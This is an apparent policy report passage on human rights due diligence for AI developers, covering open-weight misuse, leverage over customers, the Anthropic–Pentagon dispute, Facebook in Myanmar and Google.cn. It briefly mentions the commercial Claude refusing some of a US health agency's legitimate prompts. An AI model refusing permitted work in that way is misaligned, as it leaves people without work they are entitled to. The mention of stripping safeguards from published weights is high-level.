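The developer is probably *linked* to the harm if it told customers which languages it had tested and warned them about the rest. It probably *contributed* if it marketed the model as multilingual without that warning, helped adapt it for benefits advice, or ignored complaints from Arabic speakers. The harm also required the chatbot company's false advertising and the public bodies' failure to test, so the developer's conduct was not enough by itself. One could still argue that the developer *caused* the harm because the flaw is in the model and any customer's product would inherit it.

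A ban in the contract does not settle how responsible the developer is, though it can relieve the developer of some duties under the EU AI Act. In BSR's account of the Guiding Principles, lacking a policy counts against a company, but if the company had a policy and never enforced it, there would still be questions about what the company knew and what it did in response.

Harms are also harder for a developer to notice when other companies stand between it and users. BSR observes that the companies that offer products to users are best placed to see problems, but may have no direct relationship with anyone who can fix the model. A developer that sells through resellers could go months without hearing about a problem. It should give every company using its model a way to report harm, including those that have no contract with it.

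### Misuse of published weights

Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights, and a stranger retrains a copy to remove its safeguards and sells a service that makes fake sexual images of schoolgirls.

BSR counts users among a company's business relationships, so it is hard for the developer to argue that it isn't involved at all because it has no such relationship with somebody who downloads a free file. There is a better argument that the developer is *linked* to the harm, because the stranger dismantled the safeguards, broke the licence and made the images, and the developer had no way of knowing. The argument for *contribution* is that the developer supplied an essential component, could foresee that somebody would strip out the safeguards, and chose a form of release that left it unable to respond. *Cause* is implausible because the harm depends on the stranger's decision.

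Most of the relevant evidence dates from before publication. A developer can reasonably say it is only linked to the harm if it removed sexual images from the training data and found that skilled testers could not easily restore the model's ability to generate them. If its testers removed the safeguards in an afternoon and it published anyway, it has probably contributed to the harm. The developer of a model that trails the field can fairly argue that its release added little because equally capable weights were already available. This argument does not help the developer of the most capable open model, and if every developer relied on it, nobody would be responsible.

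A publisher that learns of misuse after release can do less than a company hosting a model, but it can warn the websites that distribute altered copies, help investigators recognise the images, and apply what it has learned to the next model. If it releases the next model with the same weakness, it can no longer say that the harm was unforeseeable.

### How much to fix in the model itself

In all three pathways, the developer could have changed the model before release. BSR argues that comprehensive mitigation at the model level "may not be possible or appropriate". It may not be possible because the developer doesn't yet know how people will use a general-purpose model, so it can't design precise safeguards. Comprehensive mitigation may also be inappropriate because the right response depends on the setting, as the previous section noted, and many broad restrictions would make the model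 worse for every product built on it.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) contains an example of an overly broad restriction. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to adapt the model to the agency's work.

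The main reply to BSR is that only the developer can change the model. A benefits office, for example, cannot retrain it. BSR partly accepts this. It assigns technical work on the model to the developer, and says that preventing hate speech may require cleaner data from suppliers, further training by the developer and better filters in the final product. If the developer doesn't do its share, nobody else can. Publishing the weights makes the problem worse, because the developer also gives up its later leverage. BSR treats the lack of control over open models as a limit on what their developers can do, but the developer chose that limit and could have kept the model on its own servers.

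BSR is right to argue against one set of strict rules for everyone, but its argument does not justify leaving the model unprotected. The developer should build the model to prevent outputs that have almost no legitimate use, such as sexual images of children. Where the harm depends on the setting, the developer can start with a cautious default and relax it for customers whose purpose it has checked, much as Anthropic did for the health agency. A developer that publishes weights cannot check anyone's purpose, so it has to choose one level of protection for novelists, researchers and stalkers alike. If no level is acceptable, that is a reason not to publish the weights.

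### Leverage over customers

A developer can influence customers through contract terms, usage policies, monitoring, suspension and, finally, ending the relationship. BSR adds training, product design, direct discussion and joint action with other companies. How well these measures work depends mostly on who runs the model.

| Means of leverage | Customer using a model the developer hosts | Government or contractor running the model itself | Anyone with published weights |
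|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms and usage policy | Can ban uses and require testing | Can do the same, but the developer may never learn of a breach | A licence can ban uses, but strangers may ignore it |
| Monitoring | Can detect some misuse automatically | Only what the customer agrees to share | None |
| Suspension | Immediate | May be technically impossible | None |
| Exit | Ends all access | Ends the supply of new models; the old one may keep working | Ends official distribution only |

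Leverage is usually greatest before the customer signs, when the developer can still refuse the sale or demand a right to inspect. Afterwards, each way of influencing the customer has drawbacks. Monitoring may mean keeping records of what people ask, and records of that kind endangered Yahoo's users in China. Suspending a hospital's access because one employee misused a model could harm patients. A developer can reduce this risk by agreeing in advance on graduated steps, such as closing one account or switching off one feature, to take before it considers ending the relationship.

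### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Governments are the hardest customers to influence because they also make the law. Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) is the clearest test so far. The facts here come from the California court unless otherwise noted.

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon accepted these terms for some time. It gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

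In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

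Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal designation in early March was narrower, excluding Anthropic from certain defence systems and contracts.

The two prohibitions protect the rights to life and privacy, but the privacy limit covers only Americans. People in other countries have the same right to privacy under the Guiding Principles, so a full assessment would also have examined the foreign intelligence work that Anthropic allowed. The Pentagon's preferred wording, "all lawful uses", has a related weakness, because a developer that agrees to it still has to ask whether a lawful use would violate somebody's rights.

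### The conflicting rulings

The Pentagon relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin of the California court set aside the designation made under the older law, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair hearing beforehand. The Pentagon's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum, which suggested that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that the company could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it.

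On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled the other way, 2–1, under a 2018 law that covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority accepted that Anthropic might have no remote switch, but pointed out that the company shapes each new version through training and that the military will need new versions. It also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on AI regulation.

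The two rulings are compatible on the statutes, because the laws define risk differently, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older one. They conflict on whether the government was punishing Anthropic for its speech. They also emphasise different kinds of control. Lin considered Anthropic's lack of any control over a model already in use, while the D.C. Circuit gave more weight to what the company could build into the next one.

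The designation under the 2018 law still stands. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. The request was still pending on 20 November. That day, Morse's (2026) *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* predicted that the court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The California ruling has had less practical effect than its wording suggests. The Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says* reported in early September that the label remained in force.

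### Leverage against a state

Anthropic's refusal has so far done little to change the Pentagon's conduct. Hegseth told the company in February that many other vendors had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within days. Anthropic limited its own involvement, as the Guiding Principles expect when leverage fails, but there is no evidence that this has made anyone safer from surveillance or autonomous weapons.

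The prohibitions were also weaker than they seemed in the dispute. According to the California court, they were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or enforce the limits technically, so even before the dispute it relied on the Pentagon's honesty. Training the model to refuse prohibited uses would have been more effective, but the D.C. Circuit treated that kind of control as part of the security risk. While that ruling stands, the US military has a stronger case for excluding a developer that can more reliably enforce limits against it.

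Refusal was expensive but not ruinous. Anthropic presented evidence that cancellations could cost it hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation. Its order, excerpted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), cited Amodei's statement that the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected and signs that the publicity had helped sales. A smaller developer, or one that depended on defence contracts, might not have survived. Anthropic also kept some bargaining power because the government wanted its technology. Within weeks of the ban, officials were discussing how agencies could use Anthropic's new Mythos model.

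The effect on other developers may matter more. Judge Henderson, who dissented, read the 2018 law as aimed at deliberate and deceptive sabotage, and warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, likewise fears that ordinary licence terms could now count as a security threat (*D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026). Congress could address this concern by passing a defence bill, under discussion in July, that would prohibit designating a US company for declining contract terms (*Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment*, 2026).

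The government's supporters object that private companies should not have this kind of leverage. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that the military cannot plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. The Pentagon had some reason to worry. One of its officials said Anthropic had proposed that the military call for permission when it needed an exception, which would be unworkable in combat. This is a good reason to buy from another supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but a much weaker reason to penalise a company that had offered to help the military switch.

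Joint action would give developers more leverage. If every leading company had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon could not have replaced Anthropic so easily. Employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court, but only in a personal capacity. A joint refusal would also strengthen Thayer's objection, because a few companies would be deciding what an elected government may do. The companies could partly answer that objection by limiting the refusal to grave and clearly defined harms, publishing the terms in advance, and leaving the government free to build its own system.

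## A complete assessment examined, Facebook in Myanmar

In November 2018 Facebook published a full human rights impact assessment of its presence in Myanmar, where the army had driven out most of the Rohingya minority the year before. The report, *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) by the consultancy BSR, follows the UN Guiding Principles step by step, and anyone can check its reasoning. It concludes that Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, was only linked to the harm its users did. Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) concludes that the company contributed to the harm, which would mean it owes the victims a remedy.

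### The violence and the warnings

Myanmar went online quickly. In 2009 fewer than 1 per cent of its people had a smartphone or home internet. By mid-2018 about 20 million of its roughly 50 million people used Facebook, about as many as used the internet at all. Shops sold phones with Facebook already installed, and some shopkeepers set up the customer's account and kept the password.

The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim minority from Rakhine State, in western Myanmar. On 25 August 2017 a Rohingya armed group attacked security posts there, and the army responded with a campaign against the entire Rohingya population of northern Rakhine. Soldiers killed thousands of people, raped women and girls, and burned hundreds of villages. More than 700,000 people, over 80 per cent of the Rohingya in the area, fled to Bangladesh. The International Court of Justice ruled in November 2026 that Myanmar had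 committed genocide, as CBS News' *Myanmar committed genocide against the Rohingya, U.N. top court rules* (2026) reported.

Facebook had received warnings for almost five years. Amnesty International lists more than a dozen, starting in November 2012, when a Myanmar digital rights activist, Htaike Htaike Aung, raised concerns about hate speech with the company's head of global public policy. In July 2014 a false post accused two Muslim men in Mandalay of raping a Buddhist woman, and deadly riots followed. Aid workers had tried to alert Facebook beforehand and got no reply. When the government blocked the site, Matt Schissler, an academic in Yangon, contacted the company and got an immediate answer. At the time, Facebook had one Burmese-speaking moderator for Myanmar, based in Dublin.

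In March 2015 Schissler gave a talk at Facebook's headquarters, and an employee asked whether the platform could contribute to a genocide. Schissler said it could. Two months later David Madden, who had founded a technology organisation in Myanmar, told staff that Facebook might play the role that radio had played in the Rwandan genocide. Madden repeated the warning in January 2017.

The UN Human Rights Council's Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar reported in August and September 2018 that social media had played a "significant" role in the atrocities and that Facebook was an effective tool for spreading hate. According to *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar*, on the international law blog Opinio Juris, the mission also criticised the shortage of moderators and found that many users did not know the platform's rules. Mission members repeatedly reported a post that called a human rights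 defender a traitor for supposedly helping the mission, and commenters on the post demanded the person's death. The members found Facebook's response "slow and ineffective". The mission did not determine how much violence Facebook posts had caused, and it called for an independent examination of that question.

### How BSR carried out the assessment

BSR worked on the assessment from May to September 2018. It first studied Facebook's products and Myanmar's laws and history, then mapped the possible harms through interviews, ranked them and drafted recommendations. Facebook could comment on the draft before BSR finished it.

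BSR's staff visited Myanmar twice, once to join meetings Facebook had organised and once on their own. They consulted around 60 people, including human rights defenders, digital rights activists, start-ups and government representatives, and also interviewed Facebook employees. The independent visit was sensible, because people may hold back in a meeting run by the company they are complaining about. BSR kept the names confidential, which was right in a country that prosecuted people for Facebook posts, but a reader cannot tell whether any of the people consulted were Rohingya. By the time of the visits, most of the Rohingya from northern Rakhine were in Bangladesh.

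Facebook paid for the work, and BSR kept editorial control. BSR stated that the assessment was not an audit and did not cover how well Facebook carried out its policies. This was a serious gap, because the people BSR interviewed thought the content rules were mostly fine but poorly enforced.

BSR prioritized seven areas: security, privacy, freedom of expression, children's rights, non-discrimination, standard of living and access to culture. For the last two, it listed only opportunities, such as digital payments. Listing these opportunities alongside incitement to violence could suggest that they make up for it.

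### The security table

For each area, BSR filled in a table with six factors. Three describe how severe the harm is, and three help the company decide how to respond. In the security table, BSR gave a single set of answers for all seven risks, which include hate speech that moderators miss, rumours meant to start violence, threats against activists, and banned accounts that return under new names.

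| Factor | BSR's reasoning on security |
|---|---|
| Scope | Only some of the 20 million users are in danger, mainly women, minorities, activists and human rights defenders, but that is still a large number of people. |
| Scale | Severe, because incitement can cost people their lives or physical safety. |
| Remediability | Facebook can take the content down quickly. This may not restore the victim, who may already be injured, and others may remember or repost the content. |
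| Likelihood | High over the next five years, since it has happened before and is still happening. The 2020 elections and the army's anger at being banned increase the risk; better moderation may reduce it. |
| Attribution | Directly linked. Users do the harm by breaking Facebook's rules, and Facebook does not cause or contribute to it. |
| Leverage | Considerable through reviewers and software, but limited by the country's history and conflicts, and weaker on WhatsApp because its messages are encrypted. |

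The ratings for scale and likelihood are hard to dispute. The entry on scope is weaker because it counts only Facebook users. A Rohingya farmer who did not use Facebook was still in danger if his neighbours had read there that Muslims were hiding weapons in mosques.

When BSR assessed remediability, it treated taking down a post as the main remedy. Removing a post can prevent further harm, but it does not help someone a mob has already attacked. BSR came close to acknowledging this when it noted that the victim might already be injured.

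BSR's reasoning on attribution is also inconsistent with another of its tables. Under freedom of expression, BSR found that Facebook contributes to a violation when it mistakenly deletes a legitimate post. It therefore treated deleting posts as Facebook's own conduct, but did not treat choosing which posts to show people the same way. BSR described the News Feed elsewhere as a list that an algorithm ranks for each user, but the attribution entry does not discuss ranking.

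### Testing the criticisms

The most obvious problem with the assessment is that it came too late. BSR began work about nine months after the army's campaign started, and Facebook, not BSR, was responsible for the delay. Amnesty International asked Meta whether it had done any human rights due diligence on Myanmar between 2011 and 2017, but the company declined to answer because of pending lawsuits.

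Opinio Juris also objected that BSR looked to the future instead of judging Facebook's past conduct. It noted that BSR aimed to "identify and prioritize" harms, whereas Principle 18 calls on companies to identify and *assess* them. BSR's report supports this criticism too. It says its findings focus on the future, and it uses past events mainly to estimate what is likely to happen next. The report names the Rohingya only twice outside its bibliography.

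Dunstan Allison-Hope of BSR defended this choice on the day of publication in *Our Human Rights Impact Assessment of Facebook in Myanmar*, explaining that the consultants did not want to repeat what was already known and asked instead how they could help to protect people in future. That is a fair reason not to re-examine the atrocities, which the UN mission had documented. But the mission had left Facebook's part in the violence for others to examine, and BSR was well placed to do so because it had access to the company's staff and documents. An assessment that covers only the future also cannot establish whether the company owes anyone a remedy.

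Facebook was blunter about its own past than BSR was. In the company's official response, *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, Warofka (2018) wrote that BSR had found "we weren't doing enough" before 2018, and agreed with that finding. BSR reported that interviewees and Facebook thought earlier efforts had fallen short, and referred to an "actual or perceived" lack of action.

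Critics also argue that BSR took too narrow a view of Facebook's involvement. BSR's tables on security, privacy, non-discrimination and children's rights class Facebook as linked to the harm, so Opinio Juris overstated this point when it claimed that BSR made no attempt to consider direct linkage. Amnesty International wrote, more accurately, that BSR did not openly address the company's involvement in harm *to the Rohingya*. The tables deal with future risks to users in general. The better criticism is that BSR settled on linkage without explaining why contribution did not apply.

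### Amnesty's case for contribution

Amnesty International found that Facebook had "substantially contributed" to the harm. Its argument uses much the same factors as the previous section.

According to Amnesty, Facebook made the harm easier because its ranking and recommendation systems favoured posts that kept people engaged, as hateful posts did. After the Mandalay riots, Facebook supported a local peace campaign by offering "flower speech" stickers that users could attach to hateful posts, but an activist involved in the campaign said the algorithm counted each sticker as a sign of interest and showed the post to more people.

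Facebook also gave people a financial reason to publish such material. Its Instant Articles programme, which it brought to Myanmar in 2016, paid publishers more when their articles attracted more engagement. The researcher Victoire Rio told Amnesty that clickbait sites then multiplied, that many of them spread stories against the Rohingya, and that some of their owners only wanted the money. The army and the Buddhist nationalist group Ma Ba Tha also bought advertising on the platform.

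Amnesty cites the warnings from Myanmar and Facebook's own research as evidence of what the company knew. A 2016 Facebook study found extremist content in many large German political groups and found that the company's recommendation tools were responsible for 64 per cent of all joins to extremist groups.

The evidence of the warnings is strong, but the evidence about the algorithms is less direct. Most of the leaked documents that Amnesty used date from after 2017. The clearest figure for Myanmar, that 70 per cent of the views of a video by the anti-Muslim monk Wirathu came from automatic recommendations, is from a November 2020 document. Nobody has shown how many more people saw anti-Rohingya posts in 2017 because of the ranking system, or how much of the violence would have happened without it.

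BSR's classification is defensible. Users wrote the posts, the army did most of the killing, and the state had persecuted the Rohingya for decades without Facebook. Rumours could also spread through other services, such as the messaging app Viber, which had about 25 million users in Myanmar in 2016. BSR warned that overestimating Facebook's link to the abuses could distract from the duties of the government and the army.

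Contribution is still the better classification, at least from the Mandalay riots onwards. By then Facebook had specific information that false posts in Myanmar could get people killed, and hiring more people who could read Burmese was a reasonable fix. It increased their number from 60 to 99 between August and November 2018, so hiring was evidently possible once the company chose to do it. This argument does not depend on how the algorithms worked. John Ruggie, who wrote the Guiding Principles, took a similar view in 2018, in remarks that Amnesty quotes. He said that a company might get a grave case wrong once or twice, but if it persistently refused to change, the conclusion that it had contributed became "inescapable".

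Meta told Amnesty that it had invested significantly in Myanmar in response to the events of 2017. It would not discuss the earlier period because of the lawsuits, and it declined to respond to the allegations before publication.

Because BSR classified Facebook as linked to the harm, it cited the Guiding Principles' rule for such companies and did not recommend that Facebook compensate anyone. It advised the company to help victims learn about remedies available elsewhere.

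### What Facebook did with the recommendations

| BSR's recommendation | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Adopt a separate human rights policy | Facebook adopted one in March 2021, more than two years later |
| Build a team that knows the language and the country | 99 Burmese-speaking reviewers by November 2018, and a dedicated product, engineering and policy team |
| Plan for the 2020 elections | Facebook tried out a plan in the 2018 by-elections, with extra reviewers and the removal of impersonating pages, and promised further work for 2020 |
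| Preserve evidence and share it with investigators | Facebook kept data from the accounts it removed, and by August 2020 had begun giving it to the UN's investigative body for Myanmar |
| Report regularly to the public | Some figures for Myanmar in 2018; a first company-wide human rights report in July 2022 |

It is hard to tell how much of this the assessment caused. BSR acknowledged that some of its recommendations built on work already well under way, and Facebook had set its target of 100 reviewers before BSR finished. The outcomes were also limited. In 2021, The Gambia, which brought the genocide case against Myanmar, criticised Facebook's stance on releasing records. Amnesty International found no mention of ranking algorithms in the 2022 human rights report.

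As a measure of progress, Warofka reported how many of the posts Facebook acted on as hate speech in Myanmar it had found before any user reported them. The share rose from 13 per cent in late 2017 to 63 per cent of about 64,000 posts in the third quarter of 2018. That is a real improvement in detection, but it does not measure how much hate speech Facebook missed. According to an internal document from July 2019, which Amnesty quotes, the company acted on about 2 per cent of the hate speech across the platform.

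BSR recommended research into how hate speech spreads, and Facebook began to limit the reach of violent posts while reviewers checked them. The company also turned off automatic video recommendations in Myanmar at least once, in response to the finding about Wirathu's video. It could therefore reduce amplification in a single country. But BSR did not propose changing the ranking of posts by engagement, which Amnesty regards as the root of the problem.

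### After the 2021 coup

In August 2018, after the UN mission's first report, Facebook banned 20 people and organisations, including the army's commander, Min Aung Hlaing. He seized power in February 2021. Facebook banned advertising linked to the military that month, although the army had advertised on the platform before and during the violence of 2017.

BSR had advised Facebook to prepare for several possible futures, including one in which the army sought more power. The free expression group ARTICLE 19 (2024) found that some technology companies refused to cooperate with the new regime and adopted special policies for Myanmar, but did not adequately follow through on them. This finding covers the whole industry, so it is only partial evidence about Facebook.

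New Mandala's *Online hate endangers the Rohingya as ICJ rules* (2026) describes a surge of online hatred against Rohingya refugees in the Southeast Asian countries where they live, after social media companies cut back on moderation. An assessment limited to one country can miss this, because the people at risk may leave and face hostility elsewhere.

### The Rohingya's claims for remedy

In July 2020 seven youth groups in the Bangladesh refugee camps wrote to Facebook about its role in the violence. They later asked it to fund a $1 million education project, a sum equal to about eleven minutes of its profit in 2021. The company refused in February 2021, replying that it "doesn't directly engage in philanthropic activities", although the groups had asked for the money as remedy.

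Refugees then complained under the OECD's standards for multinational companies. The complaint went first to the Irish contact point and then to the American one, which was still considering it in September 2022. In December 2021 Rohingya claimants also began legal action in the UK and the US, seeking $150 billion.

The American courts have so far favoured Meta. Two women whose villages were destroyed lost their case against the company in the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, and asked the full court to rehear it. Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling* reports that Meta opposed the request, arguing that the court did not need to revisit its reading of Section 230, the US law that generally protects online services from liability for what their users post. A ruling based on Section 230 does not clear Facebook of contributing to the harm under the Guiding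 Principles.

The genocide judgment of November 2026 may indirectly help the claimants' argument. Staschen (2026), in a social media post, counted 37 mentions of Facebook in the judgment and quoted a finding that the army had used its network on the platform to spread hatred of the Rohingya widely. But the case was against Myanmar, and the court cannot order a company to pay.

### The three questions

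**Did the diligence come before the decision?** The assessment came after Facebook's growth in Myanmar, the launch of Instant Articles and the violence of 2017, but before the 2020 elections and the coup, so it could still inform how Facebook prepared for them.

**Did it change the decision?** The assessment probably influenced some of Facebook's later decisions. The human rights policy and the sharing of evidence both match what BSR asked for, though Facebook was also under outside pressure to take these steps. Its boldest step of 2018, banning the army's leaders, followed the UN mission's report and came before BSR had finished the assessment.

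**Did the people at risk fare better?** The Rohingya who fled in 2017 did not fare better. Facebook's users in Myanmar may have seen less hate speech after 2018, but the published figures cover only what Facebook removed, not what happened to people.

### What a model developer can copy

BSR's six-factor table is worth copying because the assessor must give a reason for each rating, which others can then challenge. BSR also tied most of its recommendations to a specific principle, made one visit without the company, and protected the people it interviewed. Facebook deserves credit for publishing the result in full. *GNI Welcomes Facebook’s Publication of its Human Rights Impact Assessment in Myanmar* (2018) notes that the Global Network Initiative, which sets standards on privacy and free expression for its member companies, does not require them to publish such findings.

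A developer should correct the table's weaknesses and add a row on what it already knows. Suppose it plans to offer an image generator in a country with a recent history of ethnic violence. One risk is that people will use the generator to fake photographs of a minority committing crimes. The entries for that risk might read as follows.

| Factor | Entry for the image generator |
|---|---|
| Scope | Every member of the minority in the country, including those who are not online |
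| Scale | Death or serious injury if a fake photograph starts a riot |
| Remediability | None for the dead; deleting the image only prevents further harm |
| Likelihood | High around elections and after any real crime that people blame on the minority |
| Attribution | The model makes the image, so the developer probably contributes if it launches without adequate safeguards |
| Leverage | Very high before launch, and low once the image is circulating on other companies' services |
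| Prior knowledge | Test results in the local language, and every warning received, with dates and replies |

The entry on attribution is stricter than BSR's because the developer's own system would produce the pictures. For the same reason, a developer should not assume that Section 230 would protect it as it has protected Meta. The row on prior knowledge would have required BSR to list the warnings from 2012 onwards beside what Facebook did about each, which would have made its assessment very different.

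### Warning signs before 2017

An assessor in 2012 or 2013 could not have predicted the army's campaign, but much of the danger was already visible:

- **A persecuted minority.** Human rights groups had documented abuse of the Rohingya since the 1990s, and deadly violence broke out in Rakhine in 2012.
- **Inexperienced users.** Millions of people were about to go online for the first time, with little practice in telling news from rumour.
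- **One dominant service.** If most people got their news from Facebook, a false story there would meet little correction elsewhere.
- **A language the company could not handle.** Facebook had almost no Burmese-speaking staff. Most phones in Myanmar also used Zawgyi, a non-standard way of encoding Burmese text, which made it harder for software to detect hate speech and for users to report it.
- **No protection from the state.** The courts were weak, and officials and soldiers were themselves a source of the hatred.

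These were reasons to hire reviewers before Facebook gained more users in Myanmar, to give local groups an emergency contact who would answer, and to keep Instant Articles out of the country until the company could read the articles it was paying for. None of them required Facebook to stay out of Myanmar. Each has an equivalent for a language model. One example is a safety filter that nobody has tested in the main local language.

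Facebook's growth in Myanmar had no obvious moment for an assessment, because the company had no office, staff or servers there and users arrived when the government opened up the telephone market. A hosted model can spread in the same way, through a public website or another company's app. A developer therefore cannot wait for a decision to enter a country before it carries out an assessment. It can set triggers for one in advance, such as a certain number of users in a country with recent mass violence, or a first credible report that the model's output has led to someone being hurt.

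## Deciding the terms of release, with two cases from Google

By now the developer has a ranked list of harms and a view of its responsibility for each. Under Principle 19, it should act on these findings, which for a model means deciding whether to release it and on what terms. The developer can release the model as planned, with limits, later, or not at all.

### Choosing among the four options

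The developer can take the harms in order of severity and ask what would prevent each one. If a limit on the release would prevent the harm and keep most of the benefit, the developer should adopt it. If no limit works yet but a few months of testing or engineering might produce one, it should delay the release. If the harm is grave and irreversible and neither limits nor delay would help, it should not release the model in that form. A release without limits is reasonable when the remaining harms are minor, or when the developer has already dealt with the serious harms in the model itself.

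A delay should end when the developer gets a particular result, such as a filter that works as well in Burmese as in English, because a delay that ends on a set date regardless of results only postpones the harm.

A developer has to decide separately about each kind of release. Suppose a model can copy anyone's voice from ten seconds of audio. People losing their speech to illness could keep their own voices, but a fraudster could call a pensioner in her grandson's voice. If the developer offers the function only to speech clinics, it can help most patients while keeping the function from most fraudsters. It could later open the function to anyone who proves the voice is theirs by reading out a random sentence live, but it should first test whether a recording can pass the check. It should not publish the weights, because anyone could then remove the check.

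| Limit | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Approved users only | People whom an unchecked customer might harm | Individuals and small organisations may not qualify, and the developer has to collect information about applicants |
| Withheld functions | People at risk from one ability, such as naming strangers in photographs | Legitimate users lose the function too |
| Excluded countries | Users whose chats a government could demand, and groups at risk in a language the developer cannot check | People there lose a source of information, and some will get in anyway through a connection that hides their location |
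| Staged access | Everyone outside the first group, while the developer learns what goes wrong | The first group bears the risk, and may be too unlike later users to reveal their problems |
| No published weights | Future victims, because the developer can still repair or withdraw the model | Researchers and small companies depend on the developer's prices and permission, and users' chats pass through its servers |

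### Google.cn as a limited release

Google had run a Chinese-language search engine from servers outside China since 2000, but it worked badly for users in China. In *Testimony of Google Inc*, Elliot Schrage (2006), Google's vice-president for public affairs, told Congress that people in China could not reach Google.com about 10 per cent of the time. Its pages took more than seven times as long to load as those of Baidu, the leading Chinese search engine. Schrage blamed these problems mostly on filtering by the companies that carried internet traffic into China. Between 2003 and 2005, Baidu's share of the market rose from 2.5 to 46 per cent, while Google's fell below 30 per cent.

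Google spent more than a year reviewing its approach. According to Schrage, it consulted Chinese internet users, academics, human rights groups and officials, as well as its own Chinese employees. A faster service would need servers in China, which meant getting a licence and removing links that Chinese law prohibited. Google accepted this and launched Google.cn in January 2006, with three limits:

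- **Notice of censorship.** Google.cn told users when it had removed results, though not which ones.
- **No personal data services in China.** Google kept Gmail and its blogging service, Blogger, on servers elsewhere, so that Chinese police could not demand user data from it as they had from Yahoo.
- **An unfiltered alternative.** Google.com remained available in Chinese, and Google.cn's home page linked to it.

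### Whether some access is better than none

Google argued that a fast, censored service would give people in China more information than a slow one that the authorities filtered anyway. It estimated that filtering would affect fewer than 2 per cent of searches. Human Rights Watch's *Race to the Bottom*, published in August 2006, gave this view some independent support. In its tests, Google.cn offered substantially more information on sensitive political and religious subjects than its Chinese competitors did.

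Human Rights Watch still considered Google complicit in censorship. Users reported that Chinese internet providers often blocked Google.com, so the unfiltered alternative was less useful than Google suggested. Google had not published its list of banned sites and terms or said which laws they broke, so nobody could check its claim that it removed only what the law required. Human Rights Watch also rejected the idea that companies had to either censor or leave. It wanted them to resist demands together, supported by a US law and a shared code of conduct, because otherwise each would end up complying as much as the most compliant company.

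Christopher Smith, the congressman who chaired the hearing, thought partial information could be worse than none. The House Committee on International Relations' *The Internet in China* (2006) records his comparison of searches for "Tiananmen Square" on Google.com, which returned scores of photographs of the 1989 massacre, and on Google.cn, which returned a cheerful picture. A notice that results are missing partly answers his objection, but a reader who has never heard of the massacre will not learn of it from the notice.

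Amnesty International also submitted a statement to the hearing. It signed Access Now's *Open Letter* (2018), which asked Google to reaffirm that it would not offer censored search in China. The signatories argued that if an industry leader gives in to one government, others will demand the same. This objection applies to any censored service, however carefully the company limits it.

Google's argument is better than Yahoo's claim that its presence in China benefited the Chinese people, because Google left out the services most likely to lead to a user's imprisonment. It still comes close to the offsetting that the commentary to Principle 11 rules out. Google's search service benefited users looking for news, businesses or games but harmed others, including dissidents and journalists whose pages it removed from its results. The 2 per cent figure has a similar weakness, because the missing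 results were concentrated in politics and religion, where access to information most needs protection.

Google had some influence on its competitors. In *Testimony of Nicole Wong* (2008), Google's deputy general counsel said that Baidu and other leading search engines had begun to tell users about removed results after Google.cn did. Human Rights Watch recorded that Yahoo China added such a notice in July 2006. Making a limit visible to users may therefore improve practice at other companies too.

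### The 2010 withdrawal

When Google.cn opened, Google promised to monitor conditions in China and said it would "not hesitate to reconsider" if it could not achieve its objectives. It did not say what would count as failure or who would decide. According to a Washington Post report in the NZ Herald, it then complied for nearly four years with growing demands for removals.

In December 2009 Google detected an attack from China on its systems. Google's *A new approach to China* (2010) reported that the attackers had stolen intellectual property and that a main aim was to read the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. They apparently got into two accounts and saw subject lines but not the contents of messages. Google also found that outsiders had routinely been reading the email of dozens of other activists, probably by tricking them into giving up passwords or infecting their computers.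 Google cited these discoveries and China's tighter limits on online speech over the previous year as its reasons to stop censoring Google.cn, even if that meant closing the site.

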